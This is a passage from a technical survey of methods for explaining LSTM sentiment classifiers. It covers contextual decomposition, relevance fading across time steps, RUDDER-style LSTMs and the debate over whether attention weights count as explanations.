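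Jumelet and colleagues also object to putting the bias first, because its share then ignores the size of the other terms and tends to be too large. They average over all orders instead. They noticed the problem only after the paper had gone through review. Their conclusions held, but some numbers changed a lot. In one experiment on simple sentences with a singular subject, they removed all interactions with the gate and signal biases and checked how often the remaining score still favoured the correct verb. It did so in 7.7% of cases with the bias first and in 69.7% when they averaged over all orders.

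The biases themselves affected the predictions. When Jumelet and colleagues kept only what came from the biases, the model chose the correct verb in 97.3% of the simple singular sentences but only 32.7% of the plural ones. When they removed the biases' interactions, it was right in all of the plural sentences. The network apparently predicted a singular verb by default and relied on the words only to predict a plural one. A sentiment classifier could also have a default class, and no list of word scores would show it.

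### Hierarchies of phrases

A reader who can score any phrase still has to decide which phrases to look at. Singh and colleagues automated the choice with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds larger phrases out of smaller ones:

1. CD scores every word on its own.
2. The algorithm selects the highest-scoring words, together with any that come close to the top score.
3. It extends each selected group by one neighbouring word and computes how much the CD score changes.
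4. It selects the extensions with the largest changes and repeats the process until it has used every word.

The result is a diagram that scores single words at the bottom, selected phrases in the middle and the whole sentence at the top. For "not very good", it would show "very good" as strongly positive and the full phrase as negative.

In one SST review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase about a film that doesn't rise above the ordinary. Both scores were sensible, and the error appeared only when ACD joined the two phrases, which suggests that the LSTM processed each phrase correctly but combined them badly.

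Singh and colleagues tested the diagrams on eleven graduate students who had taken a class in machine learning. The students saw explanations from two LSTMs, one with 85.8% accuracy on SST and a damaged copy with 79.8%, and were asked which was better. They did better than chance only with ACD and plain CD, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. The students said they trusted a model more with ACD than with CD. For sentiment, the hierarchy made the explanations more convincing, but the study does not establish that it helped people judge the model.

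Singh and colleagues also adapted CD to image networks. The original rules worked poorly on deep networks, so the new rules divide each bias between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in proportion to the absolute size of the two parts.

### Scores that still depend on context

CD defines an interaction as the score of a combined phrase minus the scores of its parts. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out that this makes sense only if the score of each part is independent of the other. CD does not meet this condition because its two-term formula for $y_1$ also contains $y_2$, which makes the phrase's share of an activation depend on the surrounding words. In ACD, the surrounding words affect this share through the division of the biases.

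Adding the final $\tanh$ back to the two-word example makes this visible. "Charming" has $\beta = 0.20$ and $\gamma = -0.82$, so its share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(-0.62) - \tanh(-0.82)\big] = 0.16$$

If "charming" were followed by a zeroed word instead of "tedious", $\gamma$ would be 0 and the share would be 0.20. The score of "charming" therefore includes part of the two words' joint effect, although CD is meant to exclude it.

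Jin and colleagues propose to average over many contexts. In their sampling and occlusion algorithm, a language model trained on the same texts suggests replacements for the words around the phrase. For each of $K$ altered sentences $x^{(k)}$, the method records how the score changes when padding replaces the phrase $p$:

$$R_p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f_c(x^{(k)}) - f_c(x^{(k)} \text{ with } p \text{ padded})\big]$$

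The experiments used 20 samples, with up to ten neighbouring words replaced. A related algorithm, sampling and contextual decomposition, keeps contextual decomposition's forward pass but averages the phrase's effect on each activation function over the sampled contexts.

To compare the methods, they trained an LSTM and the transformer BERT on whole SST sentences, without the phrase labels, and then correlated the explanation scores of phrases with the ratings that people had given them:

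| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Running the network on the phrase alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Sampling clearly helped with BERT. For the LSTM, it was hardly better than running the network on the phrase alone, which takes one short forward pass. CD did no better than occlusion, and ACD did far worse, despite its success with the graduate students. *Contextual Decomposition*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide to the method, describes CD as unsuitable for transformers, which is consistent with its low result for BERT.

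The comparison favours methods that ignore context, because the SST raters saw each phrase without its sentence. A CD score that correctly reflected an unusual use of a phrase would lower the correlation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe the network's general behaviour because they are averaged over contexts. In "so bad it is good", for example, such a score estimates how "bad" usually affects the network's output, which may differ from its effect in that sentence.

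## How relevance fades across time steps

In the two-word example, a single forget gate reduced the contribution of "charming" to the cell from 0.40 to 0.10. In a 21-word sentence, the first word's contribution passes through 20 such gates before the network computes its score, so the word can end up with almost no relevance even if it is the strongest in the sentence. When a heatmap highlights only the last few words, the heatmap alone doesn't show why. The network may have lost the information from the early words, in which case their low relevance is correct, or it may still depend on them, in which case the explanation method has missed their influence.

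### Gradients over many steps

In the plain recurrent network, $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$, a small change to a word vector $x_t$ changes $h_t$, which changes $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to the score. The chain rule multiplies the effects of these steps:

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_t} = w_c^{\top}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, D_t V, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} = D_k W$$

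The diagonal matrix $D_k$ contains the slopes of the $\tanh$, $1 - h_k^2$. The Jacobian of step $k$, $J_k$, contains the derivative of each entry of the new hidden state with respect to each entry of the old one. The number of Jacobians in a word's gradient rises from zero for the last word to $T-1$ for the first.

With a single hidden unit, each Jacobian is a single number. Suppose $W$ is 1 and the hidden state stays at 0.5, where the slope is 0.75. Each step then multiplies the gradient by 0.75, and after 20 steps only 0.3% of it remains. If $W$ is 1.5 instead, the factor is 1.125 and the gradient grows about tenfold over the same 20 steps.

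*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients in larger networks. Let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for $\tanh$ and 1/4 for the sigmoid. The gradient must vanish over long distances if the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is smaller than $1/\gamma$ in absolute value. It can explode only if that eigenvalue is larger than $1/\gamma$, and even then it may not, because saturated units have slopes far below $\gamma$. The paper's proof for nonlinear networks instead bounds the norm of $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector and can exceed the largest eigenvalue.

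According to *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025), the gradient keeps its size only if the Jacobians have norms near 1, a condition also called the "edge of chaos". An occasional small or large factor does little harm. But the product shrinks or grows exponentially when the factors stay below or above 1, as *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

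Gradient times input is proportional to this product. Sensitivity analysis squares it, so the factor of 0.75 per step becomes 0.56, and about 0.001% remains after 20 steps.

An LSTM has a second route through time. The cell state passes from one step to the next without a weight matrix, and if the gates and signals stay the same, a change in $c_{k-1}$ changes $c_k$ by the factor $f_k$. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also conclude that the forget gate determines how much gradient an LSTM preserves. They drop every term that contains a recurrent weight matrix, on the assumption that these terms vanish, which leaves

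$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$$

This approximation overstates the fading. Along the direct path through the cell state, the output gate and the final $\tanh$ apply only once, after the last word, rather than at every step. Only the forget-gate factors accumulate.

### The product of forget gates in LRP

LRP leads to a similar product. Arras and colleagues derived it in 2019 for a simplified LSTM in which the signal $g_t$ depends only on the current word, not on the previous hidden state.

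Consider one memory cell, and suppose its final state has the relevance $\kappa c_T$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. The final state is the sum of $f_T c_{T-1}$ and $i_T g_T$. Without a stabiliser, the epsilon rule gives each term its own value times $\kappa$, and the signal-take-all rule passes all of this on to the signal:

$$R(g_T) = \kappa\, i_T g_T, \qquad R(c_{T-1}) = \kappa f_T\, c_{T-1}$$

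The relevance of $c_{T-1}$ is again a constant times the cell state, but the constant is now $\kappa f_T$. The same step therefore gives $R(g_{T-1}) = \kappa f_T\, i_{T-1} g_{T-1}$, and each further step back adds one forget gate. For word $t$ the result is

$$R_t = \kappa \cdot \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \cdot i_t g_t$$

A word's relevance is its contribution to the cell, multiplied by all later forget gates and by a constant that is the same for every word. Apart from the constant, cell decomposition computes the same quantity. In a larger network, each cell has its own constant and gates, and a word's relevance is the sum over the cells, minus any share assigned to the biases.

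The table shows how much of a word's original contribution remains if the forget gate has the same value at every step. The last column uses the average length of the Yelp reviews in the tests by Murdoch and Szlam.

| Forget gate | After 5 more words | After 20 more words | After 160 more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 20% |

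Arras and colleagues conclude that only the few most recent time steps receive relevance unless the forget gate equals 1. This is too strong for a 20-word sentence, since a gate of 0.99 preserves most of the first word's contribution. Small differences in the gate value matter a great deal in longer texts. Gate values also vary within a trained network, which can keep one cell almost unchanged for a whole review and clear another after every few words.

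In the simplified LSTM, this fading is accurate because the same product of forget gates reduces both a word's relevance and what is left of the word in the cell. In a standard LSTM, early words can also affect the score through later signals and later gates. LRP follows the signals, but its signal-take-all rule ignores the gates.

### Forgotten or still in use

With gradients, low relevance is weaker evidence that a word has gone from the network's memory. Pascanu and colleagues point out that when the product of Jacobians goes to zero, the network is close to an attractor, a state it returns to from anywhere nearby. Small changes to an early hidden state then make no difference at the end. But a large change might still move the network to a different attractor, which is one way a network can store a word.

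A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the effect. Let

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

and let the score be the last hidden state. The text has 20 words. The first has the value 0.5 and the other 19 have the value 0. The hidden state rises from 0.46 to 0.73 and 0.90, then settles near 0.96. If the first value were −0.5, the state would settle near −0.96, so the first word alone determines whether the score is positive or negative.

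The gradient for that word is only about $10^{-14}$, because near 0.96 each step multiplies it by roughly 0.17. The methods disagree completely about the word:

- Gradient times input gives it practically zero.
- Occlusion gives it 0.96, since the hidden state stays at zero without it.
- LRP also gives it 0.96. It passes relevance through the $\tanh$ unchanged, and at each later step the old hidden state is the only nonzero term in the sum.
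- Integrated gradients with a zero baseline should give it 0.96 by completeness, but a computer would have trouble finding this value. Almost the entire integral comes from a tiny stretch near the baseline, where the gradient exceeds 500,000. A sum over 300 evenly spaced points would either miss that stretch or greatly overestimate it.

A heatmap alone cannot show whether a network has forgotten a word. One test is to replace the word with its opposite and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the word had no effect on that sentence's score, though it might still have mattered if another word had not made the same point. Another test is to train and test the network on texts in which only the early part contains the answer. If the network does no better than chance, it cannot be using that part correctly. If it does well, it must be using that part, and an explanation that gives the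 early part no relevance is wrong about what the prediction depends on.

### Important features at known times

Ismail and colleagues ran a test of this second kind on artificial sequences of 100 time steps with 100 features each. The values were random noise, but in a box of important features they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered the first 30 steps, steps 30 to 70, or the last 30.

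They explained predictions with the absolute value of the gradient, which they call saliency. They used weighted Jaccard similarity to measure how well the saliency matched the box. This measure adds up the smaller of the two values at every position and divides by the sum of the larger ones, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Even the best results are far below 1, partly because the published formula compares the saliency with the noisy input rather than a clean map of the box.

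| Network | Early box: overlap (accuracy) | Middle box: overlap (accuracy) | Late box: overlap (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

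Ismail and colleagues interpret the zeros as vanishing saliency, a bias that prevents gradients from detecting important features at early time steps. The accuracies in their table only partly support this. With the early box, the LSTM classified 53.4% of examples correctly, which is close to guessing. It had not learned to use the early features, so a saliency map that highlighted them would have been wrong.

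The middle box is better evidence, because there the method did miss information that the network used. The LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, which it could not have achieved without the features in the box, but their saliency was zero to three decimal places. The network may have stored the class by settling into one of two stable states, as in the one-unit example, though the experiment doesn't test this.

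Three more datasets placed the box at a different time in each example, or split it into three boxes early or in the middle of the sequence. The LSTM was again close to chance on all three, with accuracies between 49.1% and 52.2%. Vanishing gradients probably contributed to both problems, since training also relies on gradients. If gradients are tiny at early time steps, the network learns little about how to use those steps.

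The bidirectional LSTM's failure on the early box is surprising because its backward half reads the early steps last, so it should use them as easily as the forward half uses the late ones. The model may have failed because its classifier took both hidden states from the final time step, where the backward half has read only one input. The sentiment classifier of Li and colleagues uses each half's state after reading the whole sentence, so this result may not apply to it.

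The results also may not apply to other explanation methods. Ismail and colleagues chose the plain gradient to represent more complex gradient-based methods, citing a proof that one can compute LRP as the gradient of a modified network. But the modification matters, since LRP and the plain gradient differed greatly in the one-unit example.

### A shortcut from the output to every input

Input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, lets the LSTM read earlier inputs again at every step. At step $t$, the network collects all inputs so far in a matrix $X_t$ and computes

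$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

The input weights in each row of $A_t$ add up to 1, so each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of the inputs. In the experiments, the average of these rows replaced $x_t$ as the input to the LSTM cell. At the last step, the cell therefore has direct access to the first input, and the gradient can reach that input without passing through all the steps in between.

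Input-cell attention removed the dependence on time in the main tests. When Ismail and colleagues limited the attention to the last ten steps, saliency reached further back than in a standard LSTM but still eventually vanished. Combining the method with others gave mixed results. When they added ordinary self-attention on top, the overlap was 0.124 for the early box but only 0.014 for the middle and late ones, although accuracy remained close to 100%.

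They also fed in images of handwritten digits as sequences, one row of pixels at a time. The standard LSTM's saliency again decayed towards the early rows, even for the digit 7, whose distinctive strokes are near the top. Input-cell attention brought those strokes back into the saliency map.

A more realistic test used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. Each scan was a series of measurements from 360 brain regions, and the network had to identify the task the person was performing. In one experiment, each series had 38 time steps from a gambling or memory task, then 10 from a rest period. Networks trained only on the rest steps did no better than chance, so the rest steps contained no useful information about the task.

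More than 70% of the standard LSTM's most salient features came from the rest period. The network's output may well have been sensitive to those inputs, but the saliency map was a poor guide to what the network based its prediction on.

Ismail and colleagues then deleted the top 10% of features and measured the loss of accuracy:

| Network | Source of the deleted features | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
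| Standard LSTM | its own saliency | 2% |
| Standard LSTM | saliency of the input-cell attention network | 6% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | its own saliency | 9.5% |

The first two rows provide the clearest evidence because they concern the same network. Removing the features highlighted by the other network's map reduced the standard LSTM's accuracy three times as much as removing those highlighted by its own. The standard LSTM had been relying on earlier measurements that its own map ranked too low.

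Input-cell attention requires changing the architecture and retraining, so its saliency map does not explain an existing classifier. When the box of informative features came early in the sequence, the standard LSTM had chance accuracy and the new network had 100% accuracy, so explaining the new network could not have shown how the standard one worked.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the artificial tests with an unchanged LSTM architecture and a different training procedure. With ordinary training, saliency detected informative features better the later they occurred. With saliency guided training, it detected them equally well at every time step. Changing the training procedure is a smaller intervention than changing the architecture, but it still produces a network with different weights from the original.

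### Where relevance falls in film reviews

Arras and colleagues measured how relevance varied with word position in their 2017 study of the SST classifier. They divided each of the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words, half of the test set, into ten equal intervals and added up the relevance in each interval. For LRP, they used absolute values so that positive and negative scores would not cancel.

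For four of the five target classes, most of the relevance was in the second half of the sentence. For "neutral", it was concentrated at both ends and distributed almost symmetrically.

Because the classifier is bidirectional, words in the middle of a sentence lose the most relevance to fading, rather than those at the beginning. If both halves had a forget gate of 0.9 throughout and every word contributed equally before fading, the two middle words of a 20-word sentence would each receive about 65% as much relevance as the first or last word. With a gate of 0.95, they would receive 89%.

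Fading would therefore produce a symmetric distribution with a dip in the middle, which resembles the result for "neutral". Fading alone cannot explain why relevance for the other classes is skewed towards the second half, unless the two LSTMs behave differently. Arras and colleagues tentatively suggest that longer reviews begin with the film's subject or genre and end with a strong judgement. If so, the skew reflects where the sentiment appears in the text. The phrase labels in SST could help test this, because they show where strongly positive and negative phrases occur in a sentence.

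Relevance from the forward LSTM varied somewhat more smoothly over the sentence than relevance from the backward LSTM. This surprised Arras and colleagues, because the architecture is the same for both reading directions. The difference presumably comes from English word order or from chance in training.

### LSTMs designed for backward analysis

If forget gates cause fading, one can build a network without them. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, designed such LSTMs for reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards. They wanted to find out which actions had led to a reward that came much later. Arras and colleagues adopted the designs in 2019 to make LRP more reliable. The main version is

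$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= a\,\sigma(U_g x_t + b_g) && \text{signal}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot a' \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $a$ is 2, 3 or 4 and $a'$ is 1, 2 or 4. It differs from a standard LSTM in three ways:

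- The forget gate is always 1, so the cell never loses anything and a contribution does not shrink with time.
- The signal is always positive. Contributions cannot cancel, which keeps the denominators in the epsilon rule away from zero. Since the memory can now only grow, negative biases between −1 and −5 keep the additions small.
- The signal depends only on the current input, and the gates depend only on earlier outputs. With signal-take-all, an input can then receive relevance only for what it adds to the cell itself.

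Under these conditions, the relevance $R$ of a cell's final state divides into simple shares:

$$R_t = \frac{i_t g_t}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} i_k g_k}\, R$$

Each input receives its proportion of the final cell state, wherever it occurs in the sequence.

A sentiment classifier of this kind would need separate cells for praise and criticism, because no cell's value can decrease. In the two-word example, "charming" could add 0.40 to one cell and "tedious" 0.72 to another, and the output layer would subtract the second from the first. The score would be −0.32 instead of −0.62, because "tedious" could no longer erase the earlier praise. This makes the explanation simpler, but the network loses the original's ability to erase what earlier words contributed.

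Arras and colleagues describe two further simplifications. The first also drops the output gate, so later inputs cannot hide or release stored content. The second drops all gates, leaving only $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$. They say this last network can still solve sequential problems because its cells can specialise in different time steps. That would require inputs that encode their position. Otherwise the sum of the signals is the same in any order, and the network is a bag-of-words model that cannot tell "not good, bad" from "not bad, good".

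### The moneybag

The moneybag experiment, which showed that signal-take-all can miss an event that acts only through a gate, used the LSTM version without an output gate. The agent moves left or right along a line that holds coins and a moneybag. Only coins collected after the moneybag count, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end. At each step, the LSTM received four binary values recording whether the agent had picked up the moneybag, whether it had picked up a coin, and which way it had moved. Arras and colleagues trained the LSTM to predict the final reward, then used LRP to distribute the prediction over the steps.

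In an idealised version of this failure, the agent picks up the moneybag and then three coins. One cell counts coins, and its input gate is 0 before the moneybag and 1 afterwards, so the prediction is 3. Signal-take-all assigns a relevance of 1 to each coin and 0 to the moneybag, even though the prediction would be 0 without the moneybag. If relevance is instead split equally between the gate and the signal, each coin keeps 0.5, and the input gate passes the other 1.5 back towards the moneybag, minus what the biases absorb.

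The trained network behaved much like this. The proportional rule and the equal split gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, but none to coins the agent had collected too early. Both rules lost a small amount of relevance inside the network, mainly at the input gate of the first time step.

Neither forgetting nor distance in time explains the missing relevance. This network could not forget, and signal-take-all would have given the moneybag no relevance even one step before the first coin. Arjona-Medina and colleagues had warned in their appendix that a network may use its gates even though LRP gives them no relevance.

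### Credit at the moment of reading

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered LRP and integrated gradients for their own system, RUDDER, but preferred a simpler method. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward at every time step and gave each step the change in that prediction. For a text, this would be

$$R_t = f_c(x_1, \dots, x_t) - f_c(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The intermediate predictions cancel, so the relevances add up to the final score minus the score before the first word. In the two-word example, the relevances are 0.40 and −1.02, the same as with plain cell differences.

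An early word does not fade under this method because it gets its credit as soon as the network reads it. The method should also detect the moneybag. A network that predicts the final reward at every step would raise its prediction when the agent picks up the moneybag, since later coins will now count. They preferred the method for its stability, though. LRP and integrated gradients use information from later in the sequence, so the credit for the same action can vary with what happens afterwards, which makes learning from it less stable.

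However, the result measures how much a word changed the expected outcome when the network read it, even if later words made it irrelevant to the final score. Measuring this also requires a network that makes sensible predictions at every point in a text. The SST classifier was trained on phrases as well as full sentences, which should help, but many sentence beginnings are not labelled phrases.

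Early events can also receive too little credit because of what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. If a later input contains the same information as an earlier one, the network can base its prediction on the later input and ignore the earlier event that caused it. They reduced the problem by feeding the LSTM the differences between consecutive inputs. Something similar can happen with a review that criticises the acting and the plot and then ends with "a disaster". A network that relies only on "disaster" may classify the review correctly, and low relevance for the earlier criticism would then be faithful to the network, even if it looked odd to a reader.

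An agent that learned from the rewards redistributed by RUDDER improved faster than a strong baseline in 32 of 52 Atari games, while the baseline was faster in the other 20. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and they cut the recordings of these games into chunks of 500 frames.

Later work in reinforcement learning kept the basic method. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) also uses the difference between consecutive predictions, but can replace the LSTM with an alignment model when only a few demonstrations are available. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) still includes an LSTM with disabled forget and output gates, though it has only 16 hidden units. All of these systems train a network specifically so that they can distribute its prediction over time, whereas an explanation of an existing sentiment classifier has to account for the effect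 of its forget gates.

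## Attention weights and other weights over time steps

The networks built for reinforcement learning have an architecture modified to make relevance easier to compute. Attention is a much more common modification. It gives a recurrent classifier an explicit weight for every time step, and researchers have often presented these weights as an explanation of the prediction. Similar weights can be calculated from the recurrence itself in a newer family of recurrent networks, which includes Mamba.

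### An LSTM with attention

The classifier of Li and colleagues bases its scores on the final hidden states. With attention, the output layer instead receives a weighted average of the hidden states at all time steps:

$$u_t = v^{\top}\tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{u_k}}, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t$$

Training fixes $v$, $W$ and $b$. The softmax makes every weight $\alpha_t$ positive and makes the weights add up to 1, so it is tempting to read a weight of 0.7 at "tedious" as 70% of the prediction. Putting the average into the output layer shows what is wrong with this:

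$$f_c(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,(w_c^{\top}h_t) + b_c$$

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is only one of two factors in each term. The other, $w_c^{\top}h_t$, is what the hidden state would add to the score if that state had all the weight. It can be negative and differs between classes, while $\alpha_t$ is always positive and the same for every class.

In the two-word example, suppose attention averages the two cell states, 0.40 and −0.62, with weights of 0.3 for "charming" and 0.7 for "tedious". The score is 0.12 − 0.43 = −0.31. The weights do not show that the two terms have opposite signs.

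Even the complete terms give the contribution of each time step, which can differ from that of the word at that step. The state at "tedious" still contains 0.10 from "charming", which adds 0.07 to the contribution of "charming". In total, "charming" contributes 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19 and "tedious" contributes −0.50. In a bidirectional LSTM, every hidden state can contain information from the whole sentence. A high weight at a full stop may mean that the network stored the sentence's sentiment there.

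The formula also shows when the weights hardly matter. If all the values $w_c^{\top}h_t$ lie between $m$ and $M$, then replacing the weights $\alpha$ with other weights $\alpha'$ changes the score by at most

$$(M-m)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\alpha_t-\alpha'_t|$$

If every hidden state already reflects the overall sentiment, $M-m$ is small and almost any set of weights gives the same score.

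### Do attention weights agree with other measures?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this kind of classifier on the two-class version of SST, on longer film reviews from IMDb, and on several tasks outside sentiment analysis. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with rankings by gradient size and by the change in output after deleting each word.

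They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Attention compared with | SST: negative, positive | IMDb: negative, positive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, bidirectional LSTM | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.37, 0.37 |
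| Deleting the word, bidirectional LSTM | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Gradient, network without recurrence | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.66 |

The network in the last row transforms each word vector separately before attention averages the results, so each hidden state depends on only one word. Its attention weights agree with the gradient much better. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM's hidden states mix words.

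Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion gives the true importance of a word. They also held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, which leaves out any influence a word has on the weights. Deletion includes that influence but agreed no better with attention. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention.

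Their other experiments changed the attention weights but not the hidden states. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. In one film review, the highest weight was on "waste", and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Over 100 shuffles, the median change in this probability was 0.006.

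Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste". They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to this maximum. They conclude that a heatmap of attention weights is misleading if it implies that the highlighted words caused the prediction.

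The tolerance of 0.01 is less strict than it looks because it applies to a probability. If the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" rises from 5 to 7, the probability of "positive" rises only from 0.993 to 0.999. For confident predictions, the alternative weights could therefore have changed the scores considerably.

### Removing weights until the prediction changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that attention averages, regardless of which words those states represent. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. Rescaling keeps the average from shrinking towards zero, which would give the output layer an input unlike any in training.

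The data included Amazon and Yelp reviews with five rating classes and IMDb reviews with ten. Some networks applied attention once, to all the words of a review. Others applied it first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. For these networks, the test removed sentences.

Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But in the recurrent networks with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these networks typically average over ten or fewer sentences.

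They next removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ordering the items by the gradient with respect to their attention weights usually worked better than ordering them by the weights themselves. In every network whose hidden states included context, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often gave a further small improvement.

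This result is unsurprising given the formula for the score. Time step $t$ contributes $\alpha_t w_c^{\top}h_t$ to the score $f_c$. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ leaves out the factor $w_c^{\top}h_t$, which is the derivative of $f_c$ with respect to $\alpha_t$. Serrano and Smith differentiated the probability of the predicted class rather than its score, so their derivative also depends on the other classes.

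Many predictions changed only after Serrano and Smith removed a large share of the attention weights, especially in recurrent networks with attention over hundreds of words. Predictions changed much sooner in models with convolutions, which let each hidden state depend on only a few neighbouring words. They changed sooner still in models without any context, where removing weights in attention order changed predictions about as soon as removing them in gradient order, or sooner.

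The recurrent layer made the attention weights harder to interpret, but it also made the classifier more accurate. With a single layer of attention, the networks without context classified 58.2% of Yelp reviews and 45.4% of IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 62.3% and 49.1% for the recurrent networks.

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the low correlations that Jain and Wallace found but object to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any network would produce the alternatives. An average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match, so alternative weights are easy to find. Even if another explanation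 exists, the original one may still be valid.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the network. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the positive class and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. Attention contributes so little on SST that shuffling the weights could hardly have made much difference, which is why they regard this dataset as borderline.

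They also trained the network repeatedly from different random starting weights. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across runs, which is some evidence that they aren't arbitrary.

To find alternatives that a real network would produce, they trained a second network to match the original's predictions while moving its attention weights away. The training loss for each text was

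$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights.

Such networks exist for both sentiment datasets. On SST, one had an F1 score of 0.823 and an average divergence of 0.514 from the original attention weights, out of a possible 0.69. On IMDb, the figures were 0.906 and 0.405. Increasing the divergence almost to the maximum lowered the F1 score to 0.888 on IMDb, while on SST the score barely fell at any divergence. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that attention can be manipulated, but conclude that the earlier experiments made this seem considerably easier than it is.

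Their last test used attention weights from one network to guide another. They trained a simple network that transforms each word separately and averages the results with fixed weights:

| Source of the fixed weights | SST (F1) | IMDb (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.592 | 0.700 |

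The original LSTM's weights helped most, while the altered LSTM's weights did much worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. The benefit is clear on IMDb, but on SST the gain over equal weights is only 0.012, or roughly 20 of the 1,725 test sentences.

The result shows that the LSTM's weights tend to be high at words that express sentiment, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. The altered LSTMs' attention weights were of little use to a word-by-word network, yet these LSTMs classified reviews about as well as the originals, presumably because the sentiment was available in many of their hidden states. An explanation that emphasised the highly weighted words would then be plausible but not necessarily faithful.

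Jain and Wallace agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter on most of the facts. Attention in recurrent sentiment classifiers correlates weakly with other measures of importance, and very different weights can give nearly the same predictions. They disagree about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace argue that if several explanations are possible, the network should highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that one of several explanations can still be useful, particularly if it only has to be plausible. But they too advise caution to anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation.

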